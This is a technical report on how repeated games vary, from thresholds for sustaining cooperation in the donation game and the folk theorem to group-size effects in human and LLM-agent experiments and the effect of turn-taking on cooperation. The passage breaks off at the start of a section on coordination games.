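# How repeated games vary, and what a general simulator of them must represent

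## Repeated games and the six ways they vary

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game has players, who may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. It also has actions, which are the moves open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of actions. Two shopkeepers setting prices on the same street are in a game, because each one's takings depend on both prices. They play a one-shot game if they set prices once and never meet again, and a repeated game if they set prices every morning. Game theorists call each morning's interaction the stage game.

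Repetition changes play because the players can react to each other. A strategy in a repeated game is therefore a rule that specifies the player's action after every possible history of play. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, define it as a function from all the earlier outcomes to the next action. Some strategies use very little of that history, such as memory-one strategies, which depend only on each player's most recent move.

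The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 now if it comes in the next round and 8.1 if it comes in the round after that. The discount factor can also be the probability that the game continues after each round, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Total payoffs are calculated the same way under either interpretation. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, multiplies the discounted total by 1 − δ to put the repeated game's payoffs on the same scale as the stage game's, so a player who earns 2 in every round has a payoff of 2 whatever δ is.

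A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The outcome need not be good for anyone.

### The donation game

In the donation game two players each choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents it as the most basic model of reciprocity. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to one player are these:

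| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating. So in a one-shot game both players defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma, and the standard names for its four payoffs are the reward (2), the sucker's payoff (−1), the temptation (3) and the punishment (0).

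Now let the two play for many rounds, and suppose both use grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once and then meets defection in every later round, where the best available payoff is 0. Defecting is therefore worth 3 in total, and cooperation holds when

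2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

In symbols, the condition is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because a player faces the same future in every round of unbroken cooperation. Once the defecting has begun, a player who returns to cooperation alone loses 1 a round and gets nothing in return. If δ is the chance of another round, 1/3 is a low threshold, because a game with that δ lasts one and a half rounds on average.

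*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reaches the condition by another route. It scales the payoffs so that the temptation is 1 and mutual defection is 0, and grim trigger is then an equilibrium when the reward is at least 1 − δ. On that scale the donation game's reward is 2/3, and the answer is again 1/3. No other strategy can sustain full cooperation between less patient players, because a player who always defects can never get less than 0 and so no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, accordingly find that players who respond to how a partner treated them can sustain full cooperation if and only if the chance of meeting that partner again exceeds c/b. (At exactly c/b a player is indifferent, which is why some authors write "at least" and others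 "more than".)

Players must be more patient to sustain cooperation when the punishment is milder. A player using the strategy win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects after a round in which they differed. If both use it, one defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes. The defector gets 3 and then 0 over those two rounds, instead of 2 and 2 from cooperating, so cooperation requires 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied programs that learn the repeated donation game by trial and error, and derived the same thresholds, c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift. In their simulations the programs reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift, even though grim trigger has the lower threshold, because grim trigger was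 fragile when learners occasionally tried a random move. Cooperation becomes possible at δ = 1/3, but players may still fail to find it.

The sections that follow take this game, change one of its rules at a time, and recompute the threshold where the change allows it.

### The folk theorem

Repetition makes many outcomes possible besides mutual cooperation. Suppose player A cooperates in every round and player B only in every other round. A then averages 0.5 a round and B averages 2.5. This is a poor deal for A, but departing from it can be worse if B responds by defecting forever. A is most tempted to defect in a round when B cooperates. Defecting then would give A 3 in that round and 0 in every later one, while continuing to cooperate is worth (2 − δ)/(1 − δ²). Cooperating is worth more when δ is above about 0.77, so the arrangement is then an equilibrium.

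The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states it in terms of feasible payoffs and minimax payoffs. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes yields them on average. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible; in the donation game it is 0. Players who discount the future little enough can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minimax payoff. The proof generalizes grim trigger. Everyone follows an agreed pattern of play, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever, so the player loses more than the departure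 gained.

This version has a gap, because punishing can hurt the punishers, who might then prefer to let the offence pass. Fudenberg and Maskin close the gap for two-player games, and for larger games under an extra condition. The problem does not arise in the donation game because its punishment, mutual defection, is an equilibrium of the stage game, so carrying it out is in each player's interest.

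The theorem allows too many equilibria to predict how people will play. Mutual defection forever is an equilibrium at every δ, and patient players have infinitely many others. Which one they reach depends on how they acquire their strategies. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally adopt a random strategy. In donation games, populations of 100 with rare random changes mostly stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 or more members and more frequent changes, cooperation reached high levels even when its cost was 99.7% of its benefit.

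The theorem also assumes that using memory doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Muhammad and Joseph model each strategy as a small machine and subtract an amount from the player's payoff for every internal state in every round. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing, and the punishing state is never used while both players cooperate. A player can get a higher payoff by dropping it, so any deduction, however small, stops a pair of grim triggers from being an equilibrium. Cooperation can still survive if both players open with a round of defection, as a sort of password, and return to that opening whenever the other departs from the pattern. The defecting state is then used from the start. In their model, which averages payoffs over the long run without discounting, the formula for the largest deduction at which mutual cooperation can survive gives 0.5 per state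 per round when b = 3 and c = 1.

### The list of six axes

The donation game's rules include several choices that could have been different. For example, it has two players, who move at the same time and know whom they are playing. *Towards a Programmable Framework for Agent Game Playing* (Lawlor, Collier and Nallur, 2018) lists such choices and calls them axes. An axis is one feature of a game's rules that a designer can change while holding the others fixed. The table gives every option the paper names and adds the donation game's position on each axis.

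| Axis | Options | Donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Two-player, multi-player | Two-player |
| Moves | Simultaneous, sequential | Simultaneous |
| Payoff | Zero-sum, non-zero-sum, rankings, range of values (bounded and unbounded) | Non-zero-sum |
| Identity | Known, unknown, irrelevant | Known |
| Communication between players | Possible, not possible | Not possible |
| Topology | Spatial, non-spatial | Non-spatial |

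In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Topology is the pattern of who interacts with whom. In a spatial game players have positions and interact with their neighbours, while in a non-spatial game position has no effect.

Lawlor and colleagues, computer scientists at University College Dublin, made the list because they wanted the same agents to play many different games, for instance 100 rounds of one followed by 100 rounds of another, without knowing in advance what was coming. They observed that most research in game theory studies strategies for one game at a time, whereas people move from one kind of situation to another and cope. Such experiments need a simulator, a program that runs a game's rules, collects each agent's moves and records the outcome. Their simulator, Arena, represents the rules as settings that can be combined.

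They wrote, "These are not the only possible axes," and described the options as the ones they were then implementing. The list leaves out duration (whether a game is repeated or one-shot), although they mention it in the paragraph that leads up to the list. It also leaves out the number of actions, although they had to account for it in a strategy they wanted to reuse. That strategy picks its move from a table indexed by the winning moves of recent rounds, and with a memory of three rounds the table grows from 8 entries to 27 when a game offers three choices instead of two. The payoff axis combines how the players' payoffs relate to each other (zero-sum or not) with the form in which the game awards them (a ranking or a value).

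### The Minority Game beside the prisoner's dilemma

Lawlor and colleagues illustrated the axes by comparing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which includes the repeated donation game as a special case, with the Minority Game. Challet and Zhang introduced the Minority Game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players simultaneously choose side A or side B. Everyone on the side with fewer players wins a point, everyone else gets nothing, and then they all choose again. The economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it is not too full, inspired the game.

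The Minority Game has no best strategy. As *Complex Systems* (2011) explains, if there were one, everybody would play it, end up on the majority side and lose. Grim-trigger punishment cannot work either, because players learn only which side won. Challet and Zhang gave each simulated player a handful of lookup tables that turn the record of recent winning sides into a next choice, and had the player use whichever table would have scored best so far. With 1,001 players, attendance at side A stayed around half, and the swings shrank as the players' memory grew from 6 rounds to 8 to 10. Smaller swings mean less waste, since a very small minority leaves winning places empty, so the players shared the points better even though each sought only their own.

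The comparison by Lawlor and colleagues runs as follows:

| Axis | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Minority Game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two | Any odd number from three up |
| Identity | Known | Irrelevant |
| Communication | Not possible | Possible |
| Order of moves | Simultaneous | Simultaneous |
| Topology | Non-spatial | Non-spatial |
| Payoff | Fixed | Fixed |

The games match on the moves, payoff and topology axes and differ on the other three. Identity doesn't matter in the Minority Game because a player's payoff depends on how many others chose each side, not on who they were.

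The communication row is doubtful. Metzler, in *Evolutionary Minority Games*, describes the game as one that forbids direct communication and contracts among the players, and on that description the two games differ on only two axes. The payoff row uses "fixed", which is not an option on the list and presumably refers to the prize of one point for each winner. The total payoff varies. With 101 players it can be anything from 0 to 50 points, and *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs* treats a version in which the winners share a set amount as a different game. The donation game's total also varies, and can be 4, 2 or 0. In the list's terms both games are non-zero-sum, so they still agree on the payoff axis.

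### Moving along one axis

Comparing these two games shows little about any single axis. If agents did well in one and badly in the other, the cause could be the number of players, what they know of each other, whether they can talk, or the stage game, since the Minority Game rewards being different and the prisoner's dilemma does not. To isolate one axis, a researcher has to change one rule and keep everything else the same, including the benefit and cost, δ, and the information.

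Changing the payoffs, with every other rule fixed, can make cooperation impossible to sustain. With b at 3, raising c from 1 to 2 raises the threshold c/b from 1/3 to 2/3. If c rises to 3, cooperating merely moves 3 from one player to the other, so the payoffs always add to zero. The threshold is then 1, and no discount factor below 1 will sustain cooperation. Nowak also observes that reciprocity has no surplus left to share when b equals c.

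Other axes are harder to vary independently. With two players there is only one possible pair, so topology can vary only when there are three or more. Adding a third player also requires a choice about payoffs. A cooperator might give up 1 so that each of the others gets 3, or give up 1 so that the others split 3. Both are fair extensions of the donation game, but the second gives each recipient half as much, so anyone comparing two-player and three-player games has to state which one they use.

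## Number of players

To extend the donation game to three or more players, game theorists usually use the public goods game. Each player either pays a fixed amount into a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor r, and all the players share it equally, including those who paid nothing. With two players, a payment of 4 and r = 1.5, this is the donation game. If only one player pays, the 4 becomes 6 and each receives 3, so the one who paid loses 1 and the other gains 3.

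### The threshold with n players

Suppose all n players use grim trigger, so that everyone pays in until somebody fails to, and then nobody ever pays in again. Let c be what a contribution costs the contributor after subtracting their own share of it, and let b now stand for everything the other players receive from it, added together. When everyone contributes, each player also receives b in total from the others, and so earns b − c a round. A player who stops contributing earns b once and 0 in every later round, just as with two players, so the condition is again δ ≥ c/b. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 costs the contributor 1 − r/n on balance and gives the others r(n − 1)/n between them, so the condition becomes

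δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

As with two players, no other strategy can sustain full cooperation at a lower δ.

The answer depends on how the payoffs change as the group grows. The table compares three rules that all give a threshold of 1/3 for two players.

| Players | r stays at 1.5 | Each player's return stays at 0.75 per unit paid in | Cost stays at 1 and the others split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
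| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.003 | 0.33 |

If r stays at 1.5, ten players split the same 6 that two players did. Each gets 0.6, so a contributor loses 3.4 to give the others 5.4. A shared well works roughly like this, since more users means less water for each. If the return stays at 0.75, which requires r to rise to 7.5, a contribution of 4 still gives every player 3, however many there are. A contributor then loses 1 to give the others 27, as with a street lamp that lights ten houses as well as it lights two. In the last column, the contributor gets no share of the pot, and neither the contributor's loss nor the total benefit changes, so the threshold stays the same.

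Adding players can therefore make cooperation harder to sustain, easier, or neither, depending on the payoff rule that comes with them.

### Experiments with people

Economists have studied group size with a version of the public goods game in which each participant divides tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the group account earns every group member a fraction of what it would have earned its owner in the private account, and that fraction is the return per token.

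*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 at returns of 0.3 and 0.75. The average contributions below come from *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013), which reviews the earlier experiments. The multiplier and the grim-trigger threshold follow from the formulas above.

| Group size | Return per token | r | Threshold | Average contribution |
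|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.26 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 46% |

Going from 4 players to 10 raised contributions from 13% to 29% when the return stayed at 0.3, and made little difference when it stayed at 0.75. The same increase lowered contributions from 50% to 29% when r stayed at 3. Contributions mostly rise as the threshold falls. The threshold doesn't strictly apply here, because the games lasted a fixed number of rounds and purely self-interested players who know which round is the last should never contribute. It is still a fair measure of how large the temptation not to contribute is compared with the gain to the group.

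Isaac and Walker concluded that group size alone had no effect, and that larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew. Nosenzo and colleagues retested the data with each group's average as a single observation and found the rise from 13% to 29% statistically significant.

Ten people may be too few to show how a large group behaves, so *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 new experiments with groups of up to 100 and 1,908 participants in total. Few laboratories hold 100 people, so in most of these experiments each round lasted several days and students earned extra course credit instead of cash. At a return of 0.3, contributions averaged 18% in groups of 4, 26% in groups of 10, 44% in groups of 40 and 40% in groups of 100. At a return of 0.75, they averaged between 38% and 44% at every size.

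The unusual procedure probably didn't cause the result. The small groups behaved much like Isaac and Walker's, and three cash sessions with 40 people produced higher contributions than the course-credit version. Participants in large groups simply had more to gain from cooperating. At a return of 0.3, full cooperation would have earned each member of a group of 4 an extra 10 cents a round, and each member of a group of 100 an extra $14.50, in the game's own dollars.

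Nosenzo and colleagues then studied the smallest groups, with 364 students who played ten rounds each. At the high return, their two-person groups played this report's donation game once per token. A token kept earned 4 points, and a token in the group account earned 3 points for each player. At the low return, groups of 8 contributed more than groups of 4 (23% against 11%), in line with the earlier work. At the high return, contributions averaged 72% in pairs, 55% in threes, 65% in fours and 49% in eights. Cooperation was therefore less common in eights than in pairs, even though the threshold for sustaining it is lower with 8 players (0.05) than with 2 (0.33).

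At the high return, first-round contributions were between 71% and 77% in all the groups, but they declined faster in the larger ones. One explanation, which Nosenzo and colleagues take from earlier work, is that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so a single person who never cooperates can make cooperation break down. If one person in ten is like that, a pair has an 81% chance of including no such person, and a group of eight has only a 43% chance. The threshold leaves this out because it assumes that everyone has already settled on grim trigger.

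Experiments with prisoner's dilemmas support this explanation. Nosenzo and colleagues describe two that kept the cost to a cooperator and the total gain to the group the same at every size, one by Marwell and Schmitt with 2 and 3 players and one by Bonacich and others with 3, 6 and 9. Under this rule, shown in the last column of the first table, the threshold doesn't change with group size, but people still cooperated less in the larger groups.

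*A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models groups whose members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. In the model, adding members strengthens the incentive to cooperate in fairly small groups and weakens it in fairly large ones. The high-return groups in Nottingham fit this poorly, since cooperation was highest in pairs.

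### Experiments with LLM agents

Experimenters who use LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the moves, also have to separate the effect of the number of players from the effect of payoffs. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds of a two-player prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a three-player public goods game. In both games the agents' cooperation responded to incentives and declined near the end. Comparing the two games can't isolate the effect of the third player because their payoffs also differed. In the three-player game they set r at 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which gives grim-trigger thresholds of 0.86, 0.25 and 0.02.

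Adding the third player also required new code. The original software looked up payoffs in a fixed two-by-two table. Huynh and colleagues replaced the table with a function that calculates each player's payoff from everyone's moves, extended the history to record all the players, and rewrote the prompts. A table would have become impractical as more players were added, since with two actions per player it doubles in size with each one.

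*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the population but keeps six players in each game. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is some probability, which the researchers varied, that all players lose what they have kept. The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models, including games that mixed two models, and used the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which agents copy others who earn more.

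With a population of 6, a single table, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. With a population of 30, randomly seated at tables of six, copying favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Within a table, whoever contributes less keeps more, so a low contributor always looks successful to its tablemates. In a larger population, a low contributor can cause its own table to miss the target while fair-share players at other tables reach it and keep their savings. A simulator therefore needs separate settings for the number of players in each game and the size of the population. When the population is larger than one game, players can also be matched with strangers.

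Here too, in the mixed games, a single defector who stopped paying in the last round often caused the group to miss the target when the others each paid exactly their fair share.

### Punishment and coalitions

In a public goods game, players can respond to a defector only by ceasing to contribute, which hurts everyone. With ten players and a fixed return to each player of 0.75 per unit contributed, full cooperation gives each player 26 a round. If one player defects and the others keep contributing, those nine still earn 23 each, whereas under grim trigger all ten drop to 0. But the defector earns 27 if the others keep contributing, so each of them would rather be the tolerated defector. Three people playing separate donation games with each other don't have this problem, because each can stop donating to one partner and keep donating to the other.

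Experimenters can let players target their punishment again by adding a stage in which they pay to reduce a particular group member's earnings. In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues compared groups of 4 and 40 under such a rule. When the return per token was the same for both group sizes, punishment still worked in the groups of 40 and raised efficiency more than in the groups of 4.

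In groups of three or more, some members may also form a coalition and cooperate among themselves while the rest contribute nothing. The coalition's members gain as long as their shares of each unit contributed add up to more than 1. With the return at 0.75, two contributors are enough. Each contributes 4 and gets back 6, and by using grim trigger towards each other they can sustain this at any δ of at least 1/3, in a group of any size. Everyone else receives 6 a round without contributing. With r fixed at 1.5, a profitable coalition needs more than two-thirds of the group, which means at least 7 players out of 10.

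Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that the definition of equilibrium does not account for coalitions that change strategy together.

### The extra condition in the folk theorem

A threat of punishment is credible if the punishers would want to carry it out. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if all its threats are credible.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player proof, if either player departs from the agreed pattern, each holds the other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the pattern. If either departs during the punishment, the punishment restarts.

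This method can fail with three players, and Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which the theorem itself fails. Three players choose heads or tails at the same time. Each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing opposite sides, so everyone's minimax payoff is 0. However patient the players are, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4. If the theorem held without conditions, patient players could sustain any average payoff between 0 and 1, such as 0.1.

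In any round, each player chooses heads with some probability. At least two of these three probabilities are 1/2 or more, or at least two are 1/2 or less. So there is a side that two players each choose with probability at least 1/2, and the third can choose that side and match both with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. That player can therefore secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in the round. Let v be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives. The punishment that follows a departure must itself be such an equilibrium, so a player who departs gets at least (1 − δ)/4 + δv. The equilibrium holds only if staying is worth at least as much, so v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δv, which simplifies to v ≥ 1/4.

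All three players always get the same payoff, so punishing one of them punishes the others equally, and rewarding the punishers afterwards rewards the offender too. Fudenberg and Maskin's extra condition, full dimensionality, removes this problem. It requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so the players can raise or lower one player's payoff separately from the others'. They can then keep an offender's payoff low for long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and afterwards give the punishers a small permanent bonus.

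Abreu and colleagues found that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if a change of origin and scale makes them identical. When the condition holds, each player can have their own punishment plan, under which they do worse than under any other player's plan. A punisher who shirks is then moved from another player's plan to their own, and does worse as a result. Abreu and colleagues also showed that for a wide class of games the theorem fails without this condition.

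The public goods game passes both tests because a player who withholds a contribution gains while the others lose. Grim trigger's threat is credible in this game even without the extra condition, as it is in the donation game.

### Finding an equilibrium

A third player also changes how hard it is to calculate an equilibrium. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an efficient method for two players, with a running time that grows only as a power of the game's size. The method builds on the folk theorem. It first works out how low each player can hold the other's payoff, which means solving zero-sum games, and standard methods do this quickly. It then finds a pattern of play that gives both players more than those payoffs and backs it with a threat of punishment.

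*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is intractable in general. The proof relies on the standard assumption that some problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, cannot be solved efficiently. It turns any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, even under repetition, match those of the original game played once. Finding an equilibrium of the original game is already a hard PPAD problem.

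A game with this property can be made from a two-player game by adding a third player who, in each round, names one of the other two and an alternative move for that player. The named player pays the third whatever they would have gained by making the alternative move, or collects the difference if that move would have been worse. Each player can avoid losing on average, the original two by making their best move against each other and the third by naming a best move. Since all payments are transfers, the payoffs add to zero, so each player must average exactly 0 in any equilibrium.

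Nobody can then promise a reward or threaten anything worse, so repetition adds nothing. If either of the original players didn't play their best move, the third could profit, so the two must play an equilibrium of the original game in every round. Anyone who could quickly solve the repeated three-player game could therefore quickly solve any one-shot two-player game. The same construction applied to a single decision-maker produces a repeated two-player game that is only as hard to solve as choosing one person's best option, so it doesn't make games with fewer than three players hard to solve.

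The result concerns games in general, and particular games, such as the public goods game, can still be easy. Borgs and colleagues conclude from it that in general games with three or more players, no efficient learning method can always be a best reply to opponents who use the same method.

The difficulty also depends on the players moving simultaneously. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2009) gives an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria when any number of players take turns.

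## Order and timing of moves

Lawlor and colleagues give the moves axis two options, simultaneous and sequential. The word "sequential" covers the order in which players act, whether a later mover sees the earlier move, and how much time passes before a player can reply. A designer can vary each of these independently. When two builders submit sealed bids an hour apart, they move in order, but the later bidder doesn't see the earlier bid. Players in a chess game by post see every move, but days pass between moves.

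### The donation game with turns

Suppose players A and B take turns. A decides whether to give up 1 point so that B gains 3, then B sees the decision and chooses whether to do the same for A, and so on. In *Autocratic Strategies for Alternating Games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2016) award payoffs after every move in such games and discount them by a factor λ from each move to the next.

If both players use grim trigger, a player who is about to move and keeps cooperating loses c now, gains b one move later, and continues alternating between the two, for a discounted total of (−c + λb)/(1 − λ²). A player who defects gets 0 from that move on. Cooperation therefore holds when λb ≥ c, or λ ≥ c/b.

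With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, as in the simultaneous game, but λ discounts only one move. A round in which both players move has a discount factor of λ², so the threshold per round is 1/9. Less patient players can cooperate because the opponent can respond to a defection after half a round instead of a whole one.

The figure of 1/9 assumes evenly spaced moves. In *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens instead place both moves within one round, with payoffs arriving together and discounting only between rounds. B can answer A's defection immediately, but A must wait until the next round to answer B's. B's temptation to defect is the same as in the simultaneous game, so the threshold stays at 1/3.

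Whatever the timing of moves, each player cooperates if the discount factor over the time until the other can respond is at least c/b. The table applies this condition to four versions of the game, where δ is the discount factor over a whole round.

| Version | Discount until B can respond to A | Discount until A can respond to B | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | δ | δ | 0.33 |
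| Turns, evenly spaced | √δ | √δ | 0.11 |
| Turns, with no time between A's move and B's | 1 | δ | 0.33 |
| Turns, evenly spaced, but B learns of A's move only at the end of the round | δ√δ | √δ | 0.48 |

The second and fourth versions have the same order and timing, and differ only in what B sees. Hiding A's move raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.48, because B makes one more donation before learning that A defected.

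McAvoy and Hauert also study games in which chance picks the next mover. If each player is equally likely to move, the threshold per move rises from 1/3 to 2c/(b + c), or 1/2, because the partner may not reply for many moves. A player who has to move more than b/(b + c) of the time, here 3/4, has a net loss even when everyone cooperates. They give the example of male chimpanzees, among whom subordinates groom dominant animals more often than the reverse. Software for such games has to award payoffs after each move, because a player may move several times in a row and moves no longer come in pairs.

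### Recovering from mistakes

*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) examines which strategies sustain cooperation when players take turns, and whether those strategies evolve. It finds that turn-taking brings no advantage and does worse once players make mistakes. A threshold of 1/9, by contrast, suggests that turn-taking makes cooperation easier.

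One paper examines memory-one strategies in the donation game, repeated indefinitely without discounting. Each strategy is a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the player's and the partner's last moves. The paper looks for partner strategies, which cooperate fully with each other and form an equilibrium.

Checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium normally requires comparing it with infinitely many alternatives. Park and colleagues proved that when players take turns, a player facing a memory-one strategy can do as well as possible by responding only to the partner's last move. They then showed that a memory-one strategy needs to be compared with only four alternatives: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move) and the opposite of tit-for-tat.

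Without mistakes, the same memory-one strategies sustain cooperation in the alternating and simultaneous games, because the conditions for a partner strategy are identical. Such a strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation. Let x be its chance of cooperating after it cooperated and the partner defected, y its chance after both defected, and z its chance after it defected and the partner cooperated. With b = 3 and c = 1, it must also satisfy x ≤ 1 − y/2 and x ≤ 1 − z/3. Win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat and grim trigger meet these conditions, but always cooperating does not, since it has x = y = z = 1.

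The order of moves can change how players recover from a mistake. Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift and one of them defects by accident. In the simultaneous game, they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. When they take turns, each player compares the last two moves, one by each player, and cooperates only if they match. After the accident, the moves repeat the pattern defect, defect, cooperate until another accident restores cooperation.

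Tit-for-tat does even worse when players take turns, because one accidental defection leads to unbroken defection. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) describes both failures and a strategy, Forgiver, that avoids them. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again whatever the partner does. If one of two Forgivers defects by accident, the moves run defect, defect, defect, cooperate, cooperate, because each answers the other with a single defection. The paper also simulates competition among the 26 strategies that a one- or two-state machine can carry out, starting from many random mixtures. With b = 3 and c = 1, 77% of the runs ended in a mixture that was 83% Forgiver.

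Forgiver alone is not an equilibrium, because tit-for-tat players earn slightly more against Forgiver than Forgivers earn against each other. Players who always defect earn less. Park and colleagues found that when players make mistakes, every partner strategy must cooperate whenever the partner has just cooperated and must randomise after mutual defection, cooperating with a particular probability. That probability is about 0.65 when b = 3, c = 1 and both players do the opposite of what they intend in 2% of moves.

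The value of y comes from the choice a player faces when its partner has just defected. Cooperating costs 1 and ensures that the partner cooperates again, which is worth 3. Defecting costs nothing, and the partner still cooperates again with probability y. The two choices are equally good when 3(1 − y) = 1, so y = 2/3, though mistakes lower this slightly. If y were higher, a tit-for-tat player would earn more because it never cooperates after a defection. If y were lower, an unconditional cooperator would earn more.

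The same balance makes cooperation fragile. Always cooperating and tit-for-tat are equally profitable against a partner strategy in the alternating game, so either can spread by chance, and defectors can easily exploit a population that drifts towards always cooperating. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. No partner strategy in the alternating game is evolutionarily stable. Win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game if b is more than 2c and mistakes are rare enough.

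Park and colleagues then simulated 100 players who copied others with higher payoffs and only rarely tried a random new strategy, again with b = 3 and c = 1. Each main simulation introduced at least ten million new strategies. Without mistakes, the two games had almost identical cooperation rates, even when they varied the benefit, the population size, the strength of copying and the rate of new strategies. With a 2% mistake rate, cooperation was consistently higher in the simultaneous game. The difference was largest at intermediate benefits and mistake rates, because cooperation evolves in both games when benefits are large and mistakes are rare, and in neither when benefits are small and mistakes are common.

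The gap in cooperation rates was smaller than the stability results suggest. In a finite population, chance eventually removes even a stable strategy, so the cooperation rate also depends on how quickly cooperation returns after it collapses.

The results held in finite games of about ten rounds or more. In shorter games cooperation was unlikely to evolve, although grim trigger is an equilibrium even in games with far fewer than ten rounds. Cooperation was more likely to evolve under strict turns than random ones, consistent with the higher threshold for random turns.

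Longer memory seems to narrow the difference. When players remembered each side's last two moves, Park and colleagues found many evolutionarily stable strategies in the simultaneous game, several of them highly cooperative. In the alternating game, always defecting was the only stable strategy over a wide range of parameters. Yet cooperation rates in the two games hardly differed. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, extend the mathematics to any length of memory, for populations that change by small steps. They conjecture that the difference between the games shrinks as memory grows, because the partner's latest move becomes a smaller part of what players remember.

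In the alternating game, strategies with a memory of one move are subject to a constraint that has no counterpart in the simultaneous game. If p is a strategy's chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation, and z is its chance of cooperating after it has exploited the other player, then (1 − p)² + z² stays constant as the population evolves, whatever the payoffs. A population that cooperates more often after mutual cooperation must therefore also cooperate more often after exploiting someone. A similar rule links the chances of cooperating after being exploited and after mutual defection.

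### Coordination games

Turn-taking has a much larger effect in games where the players want the same thing. Suppose two firms each choose an old or a new technical standard. Each earns 2 per period if both use the new one, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game because the two players' payoffs are always the same, up to a change of scale.

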